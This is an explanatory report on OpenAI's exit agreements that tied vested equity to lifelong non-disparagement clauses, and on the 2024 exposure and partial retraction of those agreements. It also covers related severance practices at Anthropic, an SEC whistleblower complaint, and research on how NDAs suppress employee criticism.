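Several clauses described a much more careful process than the one these employees went through. By signing, the employee confirmed that OpenAI had advised them to consult a lawyer, that they had done so or chosen not to, and that they were not under duress. Even someone who signed on the seventh day because the company had refused an extension would have confirmed all this. These statements would have helped OpenAI if the person later tried to get out of the agreement.

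Companies commonly ask departing employees to sign a release. But Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### Permission to sell

After one former employee declined to sign the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat, according to Vox. The new documents no longer said that he would lose his units if he refused to sign. They said that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale the company arranged, which would leave him with units he had no practical way to sell. Altman could still say truthfully, as he did that May, that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

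The Aestas agreement supported this threat better than the original one. It let OpenAI decide who could sell in a tender offer, how many units and at what price. Exit papers that CNBC saw also made participation depend on compliance with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". Even someone who had signed could worry that a critical article would count as a violation.

Former employees already had worse terms than current staff. They typically sold months later, and in at least two tenders they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI hoped to hold about one tender a year. If the price and the limit stayed the same, a former employee with $8 million in vested units would have needed four tenders to sell them all, and so would have depended on OpenAI's goodwill for about four years.

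People who had joined competitors formed a third group, who sold outside the official tender, directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. The company had a plausible reason for this. It had to give every participant in a tender the same information, which had included confidential details of its deals with Microsoft. That does not explain why someone should lose access for refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause.

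OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all "eligible" current and former employees the chance to sell at the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed. That may well be true of past tenders, but the statement did not cover how much each person could sell, and the company decided who was eligible. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was playing hardball but that it was "far from the only company" to do so with private shares. He noted that private companies generally keep wide discretion over such sales.

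Exclusion from share sales would have cost former employees more over time. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of equity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. That is an average of almost $11 million each.

OpenAI had two further powers over vested units:

- It could cancel the units of members whom it removed on certain grounds. One was a finding, made in good faith, that keeping them would be "materially adverse" to the interests of Aestas or its affiliates. Vox describes this as a power over any employee whom OpenAI dismissed, but the agreement ties it to specific grounds.
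- It could buy out a former employee at any time for the "Fair Market Value" of the units. Former employees told CNBC that they had reported this value to the tax authorities as $0 when they received their grants, and they feared that OpenAI could take the units for nothing. The fear was understandable but perhaps exaggerated, because a right to future profits can be worth nothing on the day of the grant and a great deal a few years later. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

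### One employee's 60 days

Suppose an OpenAI researcher called Anna received a single grant of units on 1 February 2022. She resigns because she thinks the company tests its models too little before release, and she plans to write an article about it. By her last day, 1 February 2024, half the grant has vested. The whole grant is worth $8 million at the latest tender price.

She loses the unvested half on 1 February, as she expected. The termination letter gives her until 1 April to sign a release and keep the other $4 million. She assumes that signing means giving up the right to sue, and she doesn't want to sue anyway.

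The General Release arrives the next day, and she has until 9 February to sign it. If she signs, she keeps her units but cannot safely publish the article. At the $2 million limit for former staff, she would need at least two tenders to sell all her units. She would have a strong reason to stay quiet until she had sold them, and clause 14 would still bind her afterwards.

She wants a lawyer's opinion, but the one she calls cannot see her until the following week. She asks OpenAI for more time, and a representative tells her that the deadline is seven days and that missing it could affect her equity. She can sign a contract she does not fully understand, or let it expire without knowing whether she will get another. Vox reports that most former employees gave in under such pressure.

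Anna lets it expire. On 10 February she still has her units, because the 60-day deadline is more than seven weeks away. Her lawyer reads the Aestas agreement and suggests offering OpenAI a plain waiver of claims, without any promise of secrecy or silence. This is arguably all she agreed to provide when she accepted the units. If OpenAI accepts, she can keep the $4 million and write the article, as long as she reveals nothing confidential. If it refuses, she at least has a record that she offered a waiver in time, but she would have to persuade an arbitrator or a judge that the company could not insist on its own version.

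In March OpenAI sends new papers, in which it no longer threatens to cancel her units but excludes her from future tenders unless she signs. Her lawyer thinks she might win a dispute over cancellation, but he is less confident about the tenders, because the Aestas agreement lets OpenAI choose who takes part. Anna could refuse to sign and keep her units in the hope that OpenAI one day goes public or changes its policy, but meanwhile she has rent and a growing legal bill to pay.

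She has to decide on 1 April. If she signs, she gives up the article to protect money she has already earned. If she refuses, she is free of clause 14 but still bound by the confidentiality agreement from her first day. Her units are also cancelled under the Aestas agreement, effective 1 February. She wants to know whether OpenAI has ever cancelled anyone's units this way. Former colleagues who went through the same process are the most likely to know, but those who signed have promised not to discuss the terms.

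## How was the agreement exposed, and what did OpenAI withdraw?

OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested units, but before May 2024 departing employees had no good way to find out whether it had. The agreement became public after a researcher refused to sign it and a journalist obtained copies. Six days after the journalist's first report, OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism for most former staff but kept other kinds of leverage over them.

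### The researcher who refused

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in the spring of 2024. In a post quoted by Piper, he said he had lost confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI describes AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is generally smarter than humans. He turned down the General Release because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he did not yet know what he would say and the thought of media attention scared him a little.

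Kokotajlo expected to lose his vested units. He found them hard to value, but he thought they would have made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. He was not sure that giving them up had been worth it.

Kokotajlo could not say everything he knew, because the confidentiality agreement from his first day still applied, but he could describe what had happened when he left. Anyone who had signed the release would have risked their equity by doing the same. He confirmed publicly that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing, so Piper had a named source to support what she had read in the documents.

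### Six days in May

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned. Together they had led the superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Leike's whole announcement was "I resigned." People outside the company spent days guessing why the two had left, and former employees did not explain. On Friday morning, Leike explained that he thought OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety.

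Vox published Piper's first report the same day, 17 May. OpenAI did not answer her questions before publication, but a spokesperson told her afterwards that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X on Saturday 18 May. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that the exit documents should never have included a provision about cancelling it. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. He said OpenAI was already changing the wording.

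Altman's apology assured former employees that OpenAI would not take their units for refusing to sign, but it did not release those who had already signed under that threat. A former employee who had signed in 2022 was still under a contract that banned her from criticising the company for life.

On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published a second report by Piper, which included copies of the exit papers and described the seven-day deadlines and the threat to exclude people from share sales. Altman answered questions about the agreements at a regular staff meeting that day, alongside Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). By that evening OpenAI had sent Vox a much fuller statement, saying it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers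 and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed. It wrote to the former employees on Thursday 23 May.

### What OpenAI promised former staff

OpenAI acknowledged in its memo that recipients might have heard, when they left, that they had to sign a release with a non-disparagement provision to keep their vested units. It said it had not cancelled any vested units and promised not to, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". According to CNBC, it also said it would not enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms they had signed. Non-solicitation terms typically forbid people to recruit their former colleagues.

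The promise about units covered people like Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign and assumed his equity was gone. The release from non-disparagement was narrower. OpenAI excluded cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and Bloomberg reported that the company was releasing a majority of past employees.

OpenAI sent former employees different versions of the email. Some of them compared the wording in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post written to establish who was still under the ban. In one version, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In another, it released the recipient from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" in the agreement and mentioned no other provisions.

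In the first version, OpenAI says only that it does not intend to enforce the contract, and it could change its mind, perhaps under new management or after a particularly damaging interview. In the second, OpenAI gives up its rights more clearly, but only under two kinds of provision. One man who received the second version had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still purely a non-profit and he had no equity to lose. He wanted to announce his release, but noticed that he was still barred from revealing the agreement. He asked human resources for permission to mention it, and they gave it.

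Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed the release when she left OpenAI. The company told her by email that it would free her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, but the original contract required both parties to sign any change. Barnes said she did not know what legal status the email had.

In practice, her email probably gave her considerable protection. American courts can hold a company to a promise if someone has reasonably relied on it, even without a new contract. OpenAI would also have had to explain to an arbitrator why it was suing a person it had told, in writing and through the press, that she could speak. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements himself, thought that enforcing one would have looked "extremely bad" for the company. Still, a short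 document signed by both sides would have settled the matter, and OpenAI could have sent one to everybody.

### What stayed in force

Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's secrets. Some could argue that OpenAI had agreed not to enforce the confidentiality clause in the General Release, if the email they received covered the entire agreement, but they would still have been bound by the confidentiality agreement they signed on joining. As Barnes pointed out, anything a person observes inside a company is likely to be confidential, so the non-disparagement clause makes a difference mainly when the criticism rests on public information. For example, a former researcher could now say that OpenAI's published safety plan was inadequate, but could not safely quote the internal test results that had convinced her.

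The exception for mutual agreements mostly affected senior people. Piper wrote in the comments on the canaries post that it covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. Hilton made a similar guess. OpenAI had a reason for the exception, because if it released the other side unilaterally, it would still be bound by its own promise not to criticise them. But it could have offered to cancel both promises. The people it did not release were probably among those who knew most about how its leaders made decisions.

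OpenAI also kept control over share sales. Its promise not to cancel anyone's units did not guarantee that their owners could sell them. When Vox asked whether it would use sales as leverage, a spokesperson said OpenAI did not expect to change its practice of offering former employees the same price wherever they worked. This answer did not cover people who had refused to sign or had criticised the company. Piper called on OpenAI to commit to never excluding anyone from sales on those grounds.

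CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI would let current and former employees sell shares at the same time and up to the same limit. This removed the lower cap on former employees' sales, and much of their reason to stay on good terms with the company for years. However, OpenAI still decided when sales took place.

Former employees can worry about equity they haven't been able to sell even when no one has threatened it. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) in July 2026 that his vested equity in OpenAI was still locked up. It was a "huge proportion" of his net worth, and he worried about what would happen to it. Private companies restrict sales for many ordinary reasons, so his case is not evidence of retaliation. But someone in his position could lose a lot if OpenAI does badly, regardless of what he is allowed to say about it.

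### Who had OpenAI released?

Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had kept its word. If it had released everyone except a few well-placed critics, the secrecy clause would still have stopped those critics from complaining. The canaries post was an attempt to get around that secrecy. Its title comes from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for customer data. If an order arrives, the company takes the notice down, so readers can infer what happened without the company breaking the law.

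The post listed former OpenAI staff and included a request for anyone free of the agreement to say so publicly. As more people did, the silence of the rest would more strongly suggest that they were still bound. By the post's estimate, more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had reported being released by about the start of June. A few others had never been under the agreement. Kokotajlo had refused it, while Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger either had not signed or had never received it.

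Several people on the list now had jobs in which they might have to judge OpenAI. They included Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. Neither had said whether they had signed. The post argued that the public could not trust someone to evaluate AI companies while that person was secretly bound not to criticise one of them.

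Hilton agreed that OpenAI should never have issued the agreements so widely, but he thought the post exaggerated their effect on such people, because most of their jobs did not involve publicly criticizing companies and some required them to give up their equity anyway. He may well be right that few of them felt constrained, but nobody outside could have known. A government official who holds OpenAI equity can declare it so that others can judge her work accordingly, but if she had signed the General Release, she was not free to disclose its terms.

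Piper provided the best evidence that the releases were real. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before 23 May later told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others then confirmed it. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. Those who had signed earlier did not always get one, but OpenAI released them if they asked.

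Piper's sources were not a random sample of former employees, but she saw nothing that set them apart in a way OpenAI could have used to release them and leave out most others. She had also publicised a Signal number for private contact, and she thought it fairly likely that anyone still under the ban would have used it. OpenAI would have been reckless to break a promise it had just made in the press while a reporter was in touch with some of the people concerned. Her evidence is enough to conclude that most people who signed after 2019 were free of the ban by the summer of 2024, but it is weaker on those who had left earlier and did not know that they had to ask.

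Few former employees announced their release from the agreement. Hilton explained that most people do not want to criticise a former employer or attach their names to a controversy, that some were still deciding what to say, and that others worried about what OpenAI could do to them by other means.

### What Altman and Kwon knew

Altman wrote in his apology, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Kwon told employees, in a message leaked to Vox, that the provision had been in place since 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote, and he took the blame for how long it had gone unnoticed.

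The papers that Vox published make both accounts hard to accept as they stand. Altman signed the Aestas agreement, which sets out the rules for the units, on 10 April 2023. Piper found that all three signatures on its last page were Altman's. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice president in charge of personnel, signed a termination letter, and Lightcap signed the General Release.

Altman therefore signed a contract under which people lost all their units if they did not deliver a release within 60 days. He apologised for this provision and said he had not known about it. His signature does not prove that he had read it, since chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers have prepared, and the provision is a small part of this one. Even if he had read every page, he would have learned only that departing employees had to give up their legal claims, because the Aestas agreement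 does not mention a ban on criticism.

His denial is also ambiguous, because "this" could mean the provision itself or the way OpenAI's staff were using it to pressure people who were leaving. If he meant the pressure, his signature does not contradict him, and Vox reported no message in which he discussed it. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the contract without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon instead apologised for "the distress this has caused".

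Kwon is in a more difficult position than Altman. The short letter with his signature stated plainly that people had to sign a release to keep their units. Human resources may have added his signature to a standard form he rarely looked at. But it was his form, and its main warning was about exactly what he said his team had only just discovered.

If the team noticed the problem a month before Kwon's message, it did so in the second half of April 2024. One release that Piper obtained, signed by Lightcap and dated 29 April 2024, still had the old terms. So OpenAI was still issuing these papers at about the time its team noticed the problem, or shortly afterwards. A company may need some weeks to rewrite its contracts, and Altman said that this work was under way before the first report. But in the meantime somebody could have told human resources, in a single email, to stop warning people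 about their equity.

Hundreds of employees had apparently accepted a lifelong ban on criticism for no extra money, and any executive who knew this should have wondered why they were signing. After one former employee consulted a lawyer, OpenAI switched to threatening exclusion from share sales, which suggests that at least one person at the company understood its leverage very well. Vox could not establish who had authorised the switch.

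The documents prove that the company's top executives formally approved the terms and had ample opportunity to know what they were, but not that Altman lied. They suggest that at least Kwon knew equity was tied to signing, and they make it hard to believe that nobody senior knew.

### A declaration and a trial

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Krueger, asked a federal judge for permission to submit arguments in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against Altman and the company. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, added a three-page declaration. In it, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the agreements and how involved he was in them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

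Markov based this on what he had seen as an employee. According to Futurism, Altman denied at a company-wide meeting that he had known about the non-disparagement clause, and Vox published the documents immediately afterwards. This could be the meeting on 22 May that Bloomberg described, since Vox's second report came out that day. Futurism also says the documents showed that Altman had signed off on the clause, but that overstates the evidence. Altman signed the contract that made vested units depend on a release, and Lightcap signed the one that contained the clause.

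By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. But he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, so he had little to gain by inventing the story. His declaration is good evidence that Altman repeated his denial to staff. Neither Goldman nor Futurism mentions Markov having inside knowledge of whether the denial was false, and he seems to have based his conclusion on the same signatures as everyone else. OpenAI did not respond directly to what he said about Altman.

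Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and Altman's honesty was one of its main subjects. Tasha McCauley, who was on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, said in a recorded deposition that board members "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the jury heard this on the same day that Rosie Campbell, another of the twelve former employees, testified about how OpenAI had disbanded its safety teams.

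When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began by asking him whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. He denied lying to advance his business interests, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Molo then asked him about accusations from former colleagues, including Sutskever and two of Anthropic's founders. Neither WIRED's account of the cross-examination nor The Mendocino Voice's report mentions the exit agreements.

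KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI and Altman because Musk had sued too late, and that Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict rested on timing, it did not settle whether Altman had been candid with his employees, and two years after his apology no court had ruled on what he knew.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and some people assumed that Anthropic did not use non-disparagement clauses. In the summer of 2024, a commentator citing private information wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. The commentator knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

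Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed in July that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity. Anthropic had come to think that even this limited use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said people who had signed the terms were free to disclose that, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against signers who raised concerns about safety at the company.

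Anthropic's practice was much less coercive than OpenAI's, because someone who turned down severance would still have kept everything they had earned. The secrecy was harder to defend. McCandlish conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, and an employee who is unsure will usually say nothing. Anthropic also began removing the terms only after the reports about OpenAI, and confirmed they existed only after someone else had written about them.

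Anthropic's promise to former employees was in one way narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI told most of its former staff that they could criticise it on any subject, but McCandlish's assurance was about safety concerns. A former employee who wanted to complain about how Anthropic treated its staff or dealt with governments would first have had to work out whether that counted as a safety concern.

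## Why do such clauses silence people even if they are never enforced?

Nobody appears to have tested OpenAI's General Release before a judge or arbitrator. A former employee who had signed it wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, according to later legal advice, the whole agreement was "unlikely to be enforceable". Yet hundreds of people had apparently signed the release, and the public heard nothing about it for about five years.

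### Could OpenAI have enforced the ban?

Daniel Kokotajlo never signed the General Release, so he was bound only by the terms he had accepted with his units, which required a "release of claims". Courts generally hold people to what a reasonable reader would have understood, and few readers would have expected that phrase to include a lifelong ban on criticism. One commenter on *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, an online discussion of the case, thought OpenAI might be tricking people who left, but that a good lawyer could defeat this particular trick.

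The Aestas agreement let OpenAI decide the form and substance of the release, but California law requires a company to use that kind of discretion in good faith. Most arbitrators would probably have distinguished between choosing the wording of a waiver and adding a new lifelong obligation.

OpenAI could not easily have fixed the lack of notice by putting the same non-disparagement clause in its hiring papers. Since January 2019, a California law, SB 1300, has barred employers from making a job conditional on a non-disparagement agreement that covers unlawful acts at work, according to *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), a draft study of such laws by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr. The law would have allowed a clause that exempted unlawful acts, but candidates would have seen it before they joined.

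Notice matters less for people who signed the General Release, because they had the text in front of them. Their best argument is that vested units were poor consideration. If the units depended on a release, OpenAI could answer that one benefit can support several promises, so keeping the units was consideration for both the silence and the waiver.

That argument works only if OpenAI was entitled to demand more than a waiver. If it wasn't, it was threatening to withhold property it had no right to withhold, and the employee could argue she had signed under duress. Another commenter in the same discussion thought cancelling vested awards would be theft if they were ordinary shares. Profit participation units are harder to classify because they exist only under a contract that also sets out how the company can cancel them.

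OpenAI could have strengthened its legal position with a modest severance payment or a promise not to criticise the employee. Either might have been enough, because courts seldom ask whether an exchange was fair. The mutual agreements that OpenAI kept in force in May 2024 were therefore the ones most likely to be enforceable.

An employee who challenged the whole contract would also have taken a risk. Under clause 2, she keeps her units only while the agreement remains effective. If an arbitrator declared all of it void, OpenAI could have argued that she had never delivered a valid release and had therefore lost her units under the Aestas agreement. Challenging only the ban on criticism would have been safer, since clause 18 removes any invalid term and leaves the rest in force. But that clause also meant that OpenAI risked little by asking for too much, because it would have kept the waiver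 of claims even if it lost.

Courts often read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which might have helped an employee in a dispute over what "reasonably calculated to harm" means. Clause 22 of OpenAI's agreement rules this out by requiring a reading that favours neither side.

The release also lacked the sentence about unlawful conduct that California's SB 331 requires. An arbitrator would probably have refused to enforce the ban against someone who had disclosed a crime. It is less clear that the omission would have protected a former researcher who criticised lawful but careless testing. Merely offering the agreement may also have broken federal labour law under *McLaren Macomb*, at least for employees who weren't supervisors, although OpenAI would have pointed to the agreement's exception for protected rights.

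Together, these defects would probably have let a former employee with a good lawyer defeat the ban on criticism. The waiver of claims and the duty to keep real secrets were much more likely to survive.

### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter to the agency's chair, dated 1 July. On 13 July, the Washington Post (2024) reported on the letter, which it had obtained from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

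Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists the four violations that the letter alleged:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret the agreements that contained these violations.
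- Employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The complaint covered employment agreements as well as exit papers, and its exhibits are not public. So the leaked General Release can only partly confirm or weaken the allegations.

The release gives little support to the allegation about non-disparagement, because clause 5 exempts reports to any agency from the ban. The clause names the EEOC and the NLRB as examples but not the SEC. A nervous reader might have wondered why, but a lawyer would have told her that the SEC was covered too.

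The allegation about consent is stronger. Clause 12 requires the chief operating officer's written permission for any disclosure of confidential information and has no exception of its own. Clause 5 overrides it, but perhaps only within the General Release. The confidentiality agreement that employees signed when they joined remained separately in force, and if it had no exception for agencies, clause 5 might not have added one. The secrecy allegation is similar. Clause 5 allowed an employee to show the release to the SEC, but she first had to find and understand that clause.

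OpenAI's waiver of awards is the closest match to earlier SEC cases. Monolith's former staff gave up "individual legal or equitable relief awarded by any such governmental agency", according to The National Law Review's *SEC Levies Six Figure Fine Against Private Company*. Foot Locker's gave up "any award of monetary or other benefits", according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). OpenAI's employees waived "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. That wording is more ambiguous, but the SEC does not need to show that anyone misread a clause.

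Kohn also told The Washington Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret laws. The General Release contains no such threat. It refers to damages, court orders, legal fees and the loss of equity. Kohn may have meant another document, but his letter does not include the threat of prosecution among its four violations.

In response, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. She did not say whether the old agreements had been lawful. A separate policy would have done little to reassure someone reading the release, because clause 19 describes the release as the entire agreement between the two sides, apart from their existing agreements on confidentiality and inventions.

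A start-up's lawyers may simply have copied an old template, without planning to keep people away from regulators. Banks and listed companies, by contrast, have had to check their contracts against Rule 21F-17 for years. The whistleblowers also had a possible financial interest, since the SEC pays awards in successful cases. Neither point affects whether the text broke the rule.

No outcome of the complaint has become public. Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded, but the agency would not confirm to Business Insider that a submission existed (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024). Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, which would have shown whether anyone had taken the consent requirement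 literally.

Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the SEC has since de-emphasised enforcement of the rule, and that it paid whistleblowers only $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, a steep decline. A fine would in any case have been small for OpenAI, which Vox valued at about $80 billion at the time. If 500 people had signed, the fine at Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 per agreement would have been $500,000, too little for the whistleblowers to qualify for an award. At Monolith's rate it would have been about $5 million, roughly the vested equity of one or two long-serving employees.

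### The price of speaking

Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested units and $1 million in other wealth, mostly her house. She wants to give a newspaper interview that would breach the ban on criticism. Her lawyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will start arbitration, and a 50% chance that it would win if it did. By that estimate, she has a 5% chance of losing her units if she gives the interview.

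If she loses, she must also pay $200,000 to her own lawyers and $300,000 to the company's, which brings her total loss to $2.5 million. If she wins, the company pays her fees. Her expected loss is 5% of $2.5 million, or $125,000. These numbers are invented, but the fees are not unrealistically high. Tyler Shultz and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees even though Theranos never sued him.

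An average is a poor guide for someone who can take the gamble only once. Losing would leave her with $500,000 instead of $3 million, and she might have to sell the house. Economists often model this caution by assuming that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, she would pay about $257,000 to avoid the risk, twice the expected cost.

| Chance of losing, as she sees it | Expected cost | What she would pay to avoid the risk |
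|---|---|---|
| 1% | $25,000 | $53,000 |
| 5% | $125,000 | $257,000 |
| 20% | $500,000 | $904,000 |

The bottom row shows what can happen if she has no lawyer. The contract states plainly that she will owe damages, fees and her equity, but not that the ban may be invalid. If this leads her to put the chance of losing at 20%, the risk feels more than three times as bad as it did at 5%, although the law has not changed. Legal advice helps a great deal, but even if a lawyer lowers her estimate to 1%, she would still pay $53,000 to avoid the risk.

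She alone bears this risk, and she gets nothing in return. If her interview leads the company to test its models more carefully, the benefit goes to the public. A former employee may accept that to give a grave warning, but probably not to make a useful but less dramatic criticism.

OpenAI also did not have to win a case to penalize a former employee. It could exclude her from a tender event just by leaving her off a list. She would then have had to start the dispute herself, over a decision that the Aestas agreement left largely to the company.

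An invalid clause costs an employer nothing until somebody challenges it, and most employers never face such a claim. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer, won a $27 million settlement for Google employees who said the company's confidentiality agreements blocked whistleblowing. He told The Washington Post that employers have learned that a leak can cost far more than litigation, "so they are willing to take the risk".

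Employers may not need to go to court to silence people. Sockin and colleagues quote an article that advises human resources managers to send "a strong letter" with a copy of the agreement to an employee who has posted a bad review, because this may be enough to get the review removed. They also describe the case of Pariss Athena, who talked on a podcast about racism she had experienced at a large technology company. Almost as soon as the episode appeared, she remembered that she had signed an NDA as an intern and asked the host to take it down, without the company having to send a letter.

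### What outsiders make of the silence

A ban on criticism does less damage when everyone knows about it than when it is secret. Suppose that one in ten departing employees at a careful AI company has a serious complaint about safety, compared with six in ten at a careless company. If nothing stops them, half of the people with a complaint make it public. An outsider who thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless then sees ten people leave without complaining publicly.

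Ten quiet departures in a row would happen about 60% of the time at a careful company, but less than 3% of the time at a careless one. So her estimate of the chance that this company is careless falls from 50% to less than 5%.

Now suppose that everyone who left had signed a non-disparagement agreement, and that only one in thirty people with a complaint still speaks. All ten departures would be quiet 97% of the time at a careful company and 82% at a careless one. She now learns almost nothing from the silence, and her estimate of the chance that the company is careless should fall only to 46%.

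Someone judging the company from outside might be a journalist, an official deciding how closely to inspect it, or an engineer with a job offer from it. If she knows about the ban on criticism, she can correct for it and look for other evidence. If the ban is secret, she will go on believing there is less than a 5% chance that the company is careless. The ban alone only deprives her of information, but the secrecy clause also leaves her wrongly confident in the company.

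Careful companies suffer too, because once outsiders suspect that secret bans on criticism exist, they can no longer take former employees' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Outsiders had the same doubt about OpenAI's releases in May 2024.

Secrecy can also inflate the signers' own estimates of the risk, because they cannot compare notes about how rarely the company acts.

### Evidence from other workplaces

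The best evidence that such contracts suppress criticism comes from *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026). The paper examines millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, and makes use of legal changes in California, New Jersey and Illinois, which in 2019 and 2020 began to bar employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work.

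The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) compares industries because its data don't show which workers had signed NDAs. The share of workers with NDAs ranges from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If NDAs suppress criticism, reviews should have become harsher mainly in the industries that use them most, and only in the three states that changed the law. Reviews did change in this way. The average rating fell by about 6%, which would take a company from 3.5 stars to about 3.3. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros".

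The drop occurred mostly at employers that already had low ratings, so the gap between good and bad employers widened. In the 2022 draft, Sockin and colleagues also found that people became about 20% less likely to conceal details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

The campaign against harassment, rather than the laws, may explain some of the change, by making people more willing to complain whatever their contracts allowed. The draft attributes 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs, and finds that the Weinstein scandal had a similar but temporary effect more than a year before the laws. That leaves most of the change unexplained by publicity. The effect of news coverage also fits the idea that fear depends on what people believe about the law, because many workers would have learned about their new rights from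 the news.

Newer research suggests that silence affects how employers behave. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after states limited NDAs, workplace safety and other conditions improved and employers filled vacancies more quickly. The paper is an early draft, so its results may change. A related draft, *Building Human Capital*, cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which limits on NDAs led to substantially more safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers. People were therefore taking more complaints to the government, even though an NDA could not lawfully have stopped them before.

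Other researchers have directly studied whether invalid contracts change behaviour, mostly by looking at noncompetes, which forbid workers to join a competitor and which some states, including California, refuse to enforce. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, surveyed 11,500 people in the US labour force. Workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and were more likely to avoid competitors when they did, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. This association may not be causal, since employers may use noncompetes for the kinds of workers who would have stayed anyway.

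Such clauses silence people partly because employees wrongly believe they are enforceable. Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to think noncompetes, including their own, are enforceable even when they clearly are not. Those who believed this were more likely to expect a lawsuit if they joined a competitor, and the belief probably caused them to pass up better jobs.

Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, ran an experiment with a finance company that made about 14,000 offers of short freelance jobs to recruiters. At random, some contracts had no noncompete, some had one on page seven, and some displayed it prominently. All of them included an NDA. A competing company later offered the recruiters work. The researchers had arranged that nobody would enforce the contracts, so any effect had to come from what the recruiters believed.

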